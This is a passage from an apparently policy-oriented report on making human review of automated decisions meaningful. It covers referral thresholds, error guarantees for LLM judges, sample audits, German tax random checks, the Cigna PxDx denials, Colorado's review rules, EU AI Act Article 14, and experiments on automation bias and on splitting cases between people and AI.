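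A fixed number of reviews also makes a claimant's chance of reaching a person depend on who else has applied. A claim with a 25 percent chance of error might be reviewed in a quiet month but become final without review in a busy one. The deployer should record the threshold it actually applied in each period, because an annual total of 60,000 reviews could include several months in which risky claims received no review.

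Minimum quotas cause the opposite problem. If a rule required the agency to review 20 percent of all claims, the agency would have to add the whole middle group. It could then accurately report that human oversight had more than doubled, but it would have spent 240,000 euros without reducing the number of errors.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Recent methods choose the threshold from a sample of cases with known answers and give a mathematical guarantee for the cases the machine decides. Much of this work concerns language models acting as judges. In most of these studies, the model's task is to compare two pieces of text and pick the one people would prefer.

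The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the strictest confidence threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, it uses the mistakes in the sample to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and it stops before this upper limit passes the target. If a model is not confident enough, the case goes to a stronger model, and if none is confident enough, the system abstains.

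In one test, the target was 90 percent agreement with people's judgements of summaries. Accepting a verdict whenever the model's own confidence estimate was 90 percent or more reached the target in only 42 percent of 1,000 trials. The method of Jung and colleagues, which used 500 cases with human answers to set the thresholds, reached it in 90.8 percent, but gave a verdict in only 55.7 percent of cases. At that rate, officials at a benefits agency would have to decide more than four claims in ten.

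For a target error rate of 10 percent, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) requires the number of errors among the accepted sample cases to be at least one below 10 percent of those cases. With 100 accepted cases, nine errors pass and ten fail. The margin of one allows for a possible error in the next, unknown case. Because models tend to favour one position, *SCOPE* also shows the model each pair of texts in both orders and treats disagreement between the two answers as uncertainty. Actual error rates were between 9.7 and 9.9 percent.

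Badshah and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over the samples a deployer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose. Jung and colleagues give a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of this, to 10 percent in the test above. In later work, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases in a second way before abstaining, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantees from two options to several.

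No method can meet an error target below a model's own error rate without abstaining on some cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates that a model that is wrong 24 percent of the time must abstain on at least 15.6 percent of cases to get its error rate down to 10 percent. By the same formula, the benefits machine would have to refer at least 2.5 percent of all claims to cut its error rate from 3.52 percent to 1 percent. That minimum assumes it refers only claims it would get wrong. With the three groups in the example, it has to refer 20 percent, because it is accurate enough only on the low-risk group.

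These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The live cases must come from the same mix as the sample. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and a change in the law or the caseload can break it overnight.
- The answers in the sample must be right. Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with people, which is a sensible goal for preferences about summaries, but a benefits claim can have a legally correct outcome that most reviewers miss.
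- The guarantee covers the accepted cases as a whole. An error rate below 2 percent overall is compatible with 12 percent for people with irregular earnings.

Measuring a low error rate also requires a large sample. If the agency checks 500 claims decided without human review and finds eight errors, the observed error rate is 1.6 percent, but the upper limit at 90 percent confidence is about 2.6 percent. The agency could not certify from that sample that it had met a 2 percent target, even if the true rate met it.

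### Auditing the cases nobody sees

Referred cases are a poor basis for judging the machine, even though people examine them anyway, because they are unrepresentative by design. In the example, the machine's outcome is wrong in a quarter of referred cases, compared with 1.65 percent of machine-final cases.

Knowing this difference in advance would not solve the problem. Compare the agency whose middle group has a true error rate of 6 percent with the one where that rate is 15 percent. Reviewers at both receive the same 8,000 high-risk claims and find the same errors, so they cannot tell from those claims that the first agency has 1,520 errors in its machine-final cases and the second has 2,600. Appeals do not reveal the full difference either, because many people with a good case never appeal.

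A sample audit can tell the two agencies apart. Suppose the first one draws 2,000 of its 92,000 machine-final cases at random and has people re-examine them fully. It should find about 33 errors, a rate of 1.65 percent. The usual formula for the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.0165 × 0.9835 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0056

or about 0.56 percentage points. The agency can then say that its true error rate is probably between 1.1 and 2.2 percent, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 to 2,000 errors. In the second agency, the same audit would find about 57 errors, far more than chance would explain if the machine's estimates were right.

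Auditors learn more from the results if they sort them by the machine's estimates. About 261 of the 2,000 cases would come from the middle group. If its true error rate is 15 percent, auditors would find about 39 errors there instead of the expected 16, and would know which estimates to correct. The agency could also draw 1,000 cases at random from each of the two groups and weight the results by group size. This would cut the margin of error for the middle group from about 2.9 to 1.5 percentage points and leave the overall margin almost unchanged. Sorting by type of claimant could similarly expose the problem with irregular earnings.

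An audit needs better examiners than ordinary referral does. If the auditors of 2,000 cases wrongly reject 6 percent of the machine's correct outcomes, they will report about 118 errors that do not exist, several times the 33 real ones. If they accept 70 percent of the machine's mistakes, they will find only ten of the 33 and report an error rate of 0.5 percent. Two people could examine each case separately, without seeing the machine's outcome, and a third could settle their disagreements. That would cost more than 20 euros a case, but only for the audited cases.

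If the agency corrects only the 33 errors the audit finds, almost 1,500 others remain. To help the claimants affected by those, it has to work out what the 33 have in common, search for similar cases and reopen them.

### Germany's random selection

The German duty to check random tax returns comes from Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code. It allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need further investigation, and sets four minimum requirements:

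- The system must select a sufficient number of cases at random for comprehensive review by officials.
- Officials must review the cases that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to select cases for comprehensive review themselves.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its aims.

The code does not specify how many cases are sufficient. The authorities must keep the details of the system secret if publishing them could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. Secrecy makes it harder for taxpayers to stay just below a threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

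The random cases go to an official before the tax office issues the assessment, so a taxpayer in the sample benefits from any correction immediately. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate, whose offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, cut its sample from 3 percent to 2 percent from the 2018 tax year, in line with other states. That is still at least 26,000 cases a year, enough for a very precise estimate if officials examine them properly.

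Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the state's audit office, found in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that officials had checked the random cases no more thoroughly than those in which they only had to follow up the system's specific warnings. The office looked at 488 random-sample assessments and found defects in 293 of them, or 60 percent. The tax in these cases was too low by a net 175,000 euros. "Defects" included failures to investigate as well as wrong amounts, so the 60 percent is not an error rate for the software.

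The weakness was in how officials gathered facts. Taxpayers now keep most receipts instead of sending them in, so an official who reads only the return cannot tell whether a deduction is genuine. Yet officials made further enquiries in only one in five randomly selected cases. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they skipped simple checks such as looking up the distance between home and work.

The working groups that adjust the risk rules for the whole country relied mostly on results from random cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz concluded that the groups could not be sure their decisions had a reliable basis. It asked for explicit instructions telling officials to examine the case in full, check items even when the amounts are small, request the necessary documents, and not accept a claim merely because it is plausible. The state tax administration replied that most of the cases dated from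 before it had trained its staff, and that officials were already changing more assessments.

Bavaria had a similar problem. Its audit office (ORH) pressed the finance ministry to handle random cases better. The ministry rejected special quality-assurance teams, saying that no evidence from other states showed they worked. The auditors pointed out that only one state had such teams. The ministry later covered the subject at a managers' meeting and in training courses. The ORH accepted in its follow-up, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), that the ministry had largely met its concerns. The follow-up gives no new defect rate, so it does not show whether the checks improved.

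### Referrals the system does not control

A random sample of 2 percent leaves the other 98 percent to the machine's own judgement about when it might be wrong. Other triggers can send a case to a person regardless of the machine's confidence:

- The claimant asks for a person or reports an unusual circumstance.
- An official picks the case, as German tax officials may.
- The case falls into a category that the deployer has excluded for a time, such as claims under a new law.
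- A separate program, built on different data or methods, disagrees with the outcome.
- A supplier's update or a court ruling casts doubt on a whole class of outcomes.

Chiodo and colleagues classify human interventions that the algorithm requested together with those it did not, because both can change the result in the same way. They add that the difference still matters for safety. It matters a good deal when the system has high confidence in a wrong outcome, because it will never refer the case to a person.

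Separate programs can be effective at choosing which decisions people should review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much bias affected each decision by a hiring system. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the highest estimates found 55 percent of the candidates whom bias had harmed, whereas reviewing 5 percent at random found 6 percent. The tool cannot replace the random sample, though, because it detects only one kind of error, and a deployer that reviewed only the cases it flagged would again learn nothing about the rest.

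The deployer also needs the power to act on what it finds when a case is flagged for review after the decision. German tax offices may examine a case at any time within the limitation period, as Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026) explains, and can issue an assessment with a proviso that leaves it open to amendment. Businesses usually receive such assessments. The proviso lets an office pay or charge quickly and check later, but it leaves the taxpayer with a bill that may change.

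All these reviews need staff. If the benefits agency has enough reviewers for 8,000 claims and uses 3,000 of those reviews for audits and outside triggers, it can examine only 5,000 of its high-risk claims. The agency should budget for audits and outside triggers separately. Otherwise a busy office will probably drop the audit first, because everyone can see a backlog of referred claims but not the errors in machine-final cases.

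## Setting up a review that counts as human judgement

Referring a case to a person only helps if the person then judges it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were denying claims without judging them. Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", on claims for care that patients had already received. The software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Mismatches went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed doctors denying more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

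Cigna disputed the report. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services, and said the software could not keep anyone from getting care because it ran after treatment. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took.

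If the allegation is right, the doctors' signatures misdescribed the process whether or not these claims needed judgement. Comparing two codes may be enough to settle such a claim, but then the doctor added nothing, and Cigna could have called the denials automatic and audited a sample. If medical necessity does take judgement, nobody can exercise it in 1.2 seconds.

### What Colorado requires of the reviewer

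The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review in SB 26-189, its Act on automated decisions. The deployer must designate an individual who:

- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision,
- considers relevant, available primary evidence,
- has training to conduct the review,
- does not default to the system's output, and
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

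Authority is the easiest element to put in writing. Cigna's doctors presumably had both authority and medical training, but on the alleged facts they would have failed the requirement to consider primary evidence. Primary evidence means something like a patient's records or an applicant's payslips, rather than a score or summary that a system has made from them. The requirement covers only "available" evidence, so it does not obviously oblige the reviewer to look for new documents.

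The hardest element to prove is that the reviewer did not default to the system's output, because this concerns how the reviewer reached a conclusion. A reviewer may agree with the system in every case for a month and still have thought about each one. Agreement alone is therefore not a breach, but the deployer needs other evidence that the reviewer considered the cases.

The last element depends on the supplier, who must give the deployer instructions for meaningful human review where such review applies. The supplier need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. An applicant's score of 41 out of 100 is not enough information for a reviewer, who also needs to know what lowered it. If the reason was a gap in employment, the reviewer can check whether the gap was parental leave.

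The 11 August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added conditions to these elements. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer's knowledge of the subject should match the seriousness of the outcome. Training should cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the system considered, and the subject itself, in enough depth for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would help. Upper management may not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation.

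The draft also banned automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. The department revised and renumbered the text before the attorney general adopted it in November, so a deployer should take the exact conditions on independence and training from the adopted version. The ban remained in the adopted rules, which Staney quotes as providing that AI "may not assist".

The requirement that a reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker is hard to apply when software decided alone. The nearest equivalent to that decision-maker is the manager who approved the system or set its threshold, and a reviewer who reports to that manager has a reason to avoid finding that the system often fails.

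It is also not entirely clear what assistance the reviewer may use. They can clearly look at the original output, since the Act requires them to understand it, but they clearly cannot use a second model that recommends whether to uphold the refusal. Because the Act does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information, the draft's wording might allow a program that condenses a 60-page file. A careful deployer would still make the reviewer open the original documents, because a summary can omit the fact the applicant is relying on.

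Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the October draft was more prescriptive than the Act, which the Chamber says requires only a trained person with authority to override. But the Act's definition also covers the evidence, the information and the reviewer's use of the output. The Chamber's objection is stronger against the conditions about steering and retaliation, which the Act does not mention. The department derived them from the word "authority", reasoning that a reviewer whose superiors can punish an override does not really have the power to make one.

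#### When checking the system is enough

The August draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and left the reviewer to work out what kind of review could do that. Not every review therefore had to reconsider the whole file. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its system counted rule violations that the company had already cleared the tenant of. Running the system again would not help, because it would still lack this information, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In another example, the data are correct and the tenant has a perfect record, so the reviewer suspects a malfunction and audits the system. If the company cannot repair it, the reviewer decides the case afresh from the evidence.

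The third example, in which a shop's system refuses a customer a store card, is less convincing. The reviewer checks that the system worked, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal without examining any underlying evidence. This is efficient if the cut-off is fixed and the score is correct. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that the reviewer consider primary evidence, and it would let a deployer answer many requests by confirming that the software did what its makers intended.

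The draft treats an override that fully reverses the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is reasonable for a single case, but making reversals a target would be a mistake, because an office could then improve its record by reversing correct decisions.

The right to a review extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The draft listed seven factors to weigh, including the size of the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumed a review to be reasonable unless the deployer shows that it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

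### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's rules start from the system. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance,
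- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

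The second item addresses automation bias only modestly, by requiring the supplier to enable overseers to stay aware of it. A warning on the screen or an hour of training might be enough to comply, although awareness of a bias does not necessarily reduce it. Colorado's wording is stricter, since a reviewer who defaults to the output has not conducted a meaningful review there, even if they were aware of the bias.

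For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to open each case. An overseer who watches error rates, can reverse individual outcomes and can halt the system may satisfy it even if thousands of decisions take effect unread. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Colorado definition, by contrast, applies to a decision about one person after that person has asked for a review, and it gives the reviewer no duty to monitor anything else. Good monitoring therefore does not ensure a proper review for the person who complains, and a deployer may review complaints well without having anyone who could stop the system.

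The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a bank or agency in the EU whose decisions are lawful only with real human involvement cannot wait until 2027 to provide it.

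The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, examined the gap between formal and real oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is not binding on deployers. The paper challenges the common assumption that adding a person makes an automated system safe, and warns that token oversight can give false reassurance and shift the blame for a badly designed system to its operator. Overseers need relevant information, the means to intervene and working conditions that let them use both, which puts much of the duty on the organisation. Even a conscientious operator will fail at oversight if they have 400 files a day and no access to the underlying documents.

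### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what all such requirements are for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account of such control, with autonomous weapons as a main example. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control over a system.

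The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Kela's change-over procedure does this in an ordinary case. The reasons come from the benefits law, the facts are the payment period and the absence of obstacles, and the outcome changes when the reasons or facts change. If parliament amended the law and nobody updated the software, tracking would fail, even if an official approved every decision with a click.

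The second is tracing. An outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing explains what is wrong with a bare signature better than the number of seconds spent on the review does. Suppose the engineers behind a system like PxDx know which codes its list handles badly but do not think of themselves as denying anyone's claim. The doctor accepts responsibility by signing, but knows neither the list's weaknesses nor the patient. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for the denial, and neither the engineers nor the doctor meet that requirement.

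#### A case nobody opened

There is a good argument that overseeing the system can satisfy both conditions for a machine-final case. Neither condition explicitly requires a person to look at each outcome, and such a requirement would make little sense in an account written for autonomous systems. If officials wrote a rule that captures the relevant reasons, and a named manager understands its error rate and accepts responsibility for it, the case is under human control even though nobody opened it, and may be under better control than one that a tired reviewer approved in two minutes.

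The opposing argument is based on the individual case. Suppose a man missed a deadline because he was in hospital, and the law treats that as an excuse. If the form has no field for it, the system cannot take it into account, so it does not track the relevant reasons in his case. Tracing also looks weak. The manager can answer for adopting a system that the agency expected to get 1.65 percent of machine-final cases wrong. But accepting an error rate in advance is different from judging this man's claim, which the manager had no chance to do.

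The first argument seems right about tracing. We hold people responsible for the foreseeable results of a policy without requiring them to know each victim, and excusing the manager would leave nobody to answer for the error. The second argument is stronger on tracking. Whether the system tracks the reasons in a case depends on whether it can take in the relevant facts, so it can be under meaningful control in general and still fail the man who was in hospital. The free-text field in German tax returns helps because an unusual fact entered there can send the case to an official.

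Oversight of the system may be enough under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but it can never amount to meaningful human review in Colorado, where someone has to consider the evidence in the individual case.

### What the reviewer sees first

Here are two possible screens for reviewing a referred benefits claim. The first opens with "Refuse", a confidence figure and an approve button, and keeps the documents behind a tab. The second opens with the claim, the documents and whatever the claimant wrote. On this screen, the reviewer records a provisional outcome before the screen shows the machine's outcome and the factors behind it. The reviewer may then change their mind but has to give a reason.

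The second design gives the deployer a judgement that the machine's output cannot have influenced. In Colorado, it also helps rebut the presumption that an output the decision-maker saw played a part in the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's August notice lists an independent judgement recorded before the output became available as evidence against that influence, along with evidence that the decision-maker never saw the output.

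Permanently hiding the machine's output is a poor choice for most reviews. The machine may have detected an arithmetical slip that the reviewer missed, and both Colorado's definition and Article 14 expect the reviewer to understand the output. Showing the output after the reviewer has made an initial judgement keeps that benefit, though it takes some extra time. The experiments on how reviewers behave are relevant to the size of the gain.

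Concealment also fails if the queue reveals the software's recommendation. Where software grants claims and people decide only the proposed refusals, reviewers know that the software proposed refusing every claim they see. The deployer can mix in claims that the software would have granted. If reviewers know that, say, one file in five is such a claim, they have a reason to read every file. The sample audit already requires people to re-examine claims of this kind, so some of them can go into the same queue if the reviewers are skilled enough to audit.

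### Time and staff

The benefits agency in the earlier example refers 8,000 claims a year. The time it allows for each one largely determines how many staff it needs. At 60 euros an hour, a 20-minute review costs 20 euros, the figure assumed in that example.

| Time per claim | Hours for 8,000 claims | Cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | About 2,670 | 160,000 |
| 2 minutes | About 267 | 16,000 |
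| 1.2 seconds | Under 3 | 160 |

If one employee has about 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings, the agency needs almost two full-time reviewers to spend 20 minutes on each claim, but less than a fifth of one to spend two minutes. Both arrangements look the same on an organisation chart, and in both the agency can truthfully say that a person decides every referred claim.

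The quicker review saves 144,000 euros in salaries. If each error costs 500 euros, that saving disappears once hurried reviewers miss 288 more errors than careful ones. Careful reviewers left 480 errors in these claims, whereas reviewers who accepted 70 percent of the machine's errors left 1,400. If hurried reviewers also leave 1,400, the extra 920 errors would cost 460,000 euros, more than three times the saving, although claimants would bear much of that loss.

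Twenty minutes is an assumption. An agency can find its own figure by timing experienced staff, without a target, on a set of claims with known answers. It should look at the spread as well as the average, because a claim with one payslip might take five minutes and one with foreign earnings an hour. A fixed allowance of 20 minutes would encourage reviewers to rush the longer claims, where they are most useful.

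Audits add to the time needed for referrals. If two people each spend 20 minutes separately re-examining every one of 2,000 audited cases, the audit takes another 1,330 hours, bringing the total to about 4,000, excluding appeals. The number of referrals also varies from month to month. Staff hired for the average month can give 20 minutes to each of 667 referrals. In a month with 1,000, the same staff have about 13 minutes for each, unless the agency lets the queue grow or brings in trained colleagues. If staff approved the excess without reading it, the office would stay on schedule and its statistics would look normal.

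### Disagreeing without a penalty

Formal authority to override the system means little if using it creates extra work for the reviewer. In many offices, accepting the machine's outcome would take one click, while rejecting it would require a written justification and a supervisor's approval. That gives a reviewer with a long queue a reason to accept. The deployer can remove the difference by requiring only the same short reason for either choice.

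Managers may also discourage overrides by ranking staff on speed or on how often they agree with the system. A minimum override rate would be no better, since the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong in each reviewer's cases. It makes more sense to assess reviewers on claims whose correct outcome is known, mixed unannounced into their usual work. Some of these should contain system errors and some should not, so that reviewers can't score well by always agreeing or always objecting.

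A fair objection to giving reviewers complete freedom is that one who dislikes the system might override it out of habit, and claimants with the same facts would get different results. The Colorado draft partly addresses this by requiring that reviewers be trained in accuracy and objectivity and protected from retaliation. A deployer can correct a reviewer for ignoring evidence or misreading the law, but should not do so merely because the reviewer's decision differed from the system's.

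### What to record

Colorado requires a deployer to keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. A log of only who approved the outcome and when would not show much. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules in October 2026, proposed keeping records of what reviewers considered.

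For each reviewed case, a useful record would contain the version of the system, the documents the reviewer opened, any provisional view, the final outcome and a reason that refers to the evidence. Another official can check a reason such as "The March payslip includes a one-off bonus, so income was below the limit", but not "Reviewed and confirmed".

Time stamps are useful but easy to misread. A file that was open for 20 minutes may have been on screen during a coffee break. Very short times are more informative, because a reviewer can't read a ten-page file in four seconds. Detailed logging also means monitoring employees closely, and reviewers who expect managers to use the logs against them may learn to produce convincing ones. An office can reduce that risk by using the times mainly to check workloads, and looking at individuals only when the test claims suggest a problem.

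The record should also help reviewers act on problems that affect more than one case. A reviewer who finds a third claim in which the system misread a payslip in the same way has reason to suspect the same error in claims the system settles without review. Article 14 calls for somebody who can stop the system, but that person may work in another department and see only monthly totals. The reviewer needs to know who that person is and be able to reach them the same day.

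## Whether reviewers correct the machine

A reviewer who has the documents, enough time and the authority to disagree may still fail to improve the outcome. Some reviewers let the machine's errors stand, and others replace correct outcomes with wrong ones. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. Experiments and court records show how often reviewers make each mistake, but few involve people who see only the exceptions.

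### Whether people notice bad advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans.

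To create the applicants, the researchers had more than 500 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose from 12 pairs of applicants, with advice from the generic model, the fair one or neither. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

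The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which strongly favoured men, as the fair one. Without advice, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when the fair model advised them, and they favoured men when the generic model did. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues often overrode the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, yet those who had advice earned no more than those who had none. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But the preferences they had stated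 beforehand influenced their choices to the same degree whether they received fair advice, discriminatory advice or none, so the fair model did not make personal bias worse.

Radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong advice in a 2023 study that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites as evidence of automation bias. The 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 82 percent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80 to 20 percent.

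HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment on hiring, in which 528 people each chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the level of bias, drawing on their earlier tests of three AI systems. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 percent of decisions. Bias fell by 13 percent among people who first took a test of their unconscious associations.

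Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, had already reviewed 41 policies that require this kind of oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also warned that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and proposed that agencies be required to show that their planned oversight works before they start using a system. The experiments support that proposal well, but the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad, because some reviewers do improve on the machine.

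### Whether overrides improve outcomes

The best field evidence comes from bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

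The law required the judges to base their decisions on the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so researchers can measure how accurate the judges were. However, a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge assesses risk well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they compared that group with the 80 percent whom the algorithm rated safest.

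The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, and the behavior of the defendants they released made it possible to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by choosing at random. The remaining 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

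The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked better than the weaker judges did. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

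The better judges would have been hard to pick in advance. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

#### When the machine is better than the person

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the result depends on whether the person or the machine is more accurate alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

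When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination was better than both. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made its results worse. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
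| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95 percent of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a sign-off.

This supports having people review the claims the AI handles poorly and letting it decide alone the ones it handles well. But an average over many tasks can't show which claims are which. AI systems have also improved greatly since these experiments, so the AI is now likely to be more accurate than people on more of the tasks.

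### Splitting cases instead of sharing them

A deployer can have people and the machine work on the same cases, or divide the cases between them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated chance of each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

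The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing them helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. As with the bail judges, people were most useful when they had relevant information that the machine lacked.

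The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-ray. If the same shadow misled a radiologist and the AI, for instance, the radiologist might take their agreement as extra evidence of disease. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that for most patients it was best to leave the diagnosis to either the AI or a radiologist without AI help.

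In review by exception, people mostly see cases in which the machine is uncertain. In the radiology experiment, the machine's estimate did harm in exactly these cases. This supports the screen design described earlier, which hides the machine's outcome until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

#### A test with a language model

Two of the same economists and a third used advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to test the division of cases more directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). They asked people from an online panel to decide whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web and earned more for correct answers.

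In the first stage, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements and always saw the model's estimate of the chance that the statement was true. The researchers used the results to find where people did better than the model. This was when the model put the chance between 33 and 69 percent, which happened with a little under half of the statements. In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tested several arrangements:

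| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without advice | 68.9% |
| People see the model's estimate and decide everything | 72.3% |
| The model decides everything | 73.3% |
| The model decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% |
| The same division, but people see the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the model worked better than having people check all of them with the model's advice. The gain over the model alone was only 1.6 percentage points, but it was statistically significant. The last two rows did not differ significantly, so hiding the model's estimate from people made little difference to the results. At least for this task, that answers the objection that reviewers would do worse if they judged a referred case before seeing the machine's outcome.

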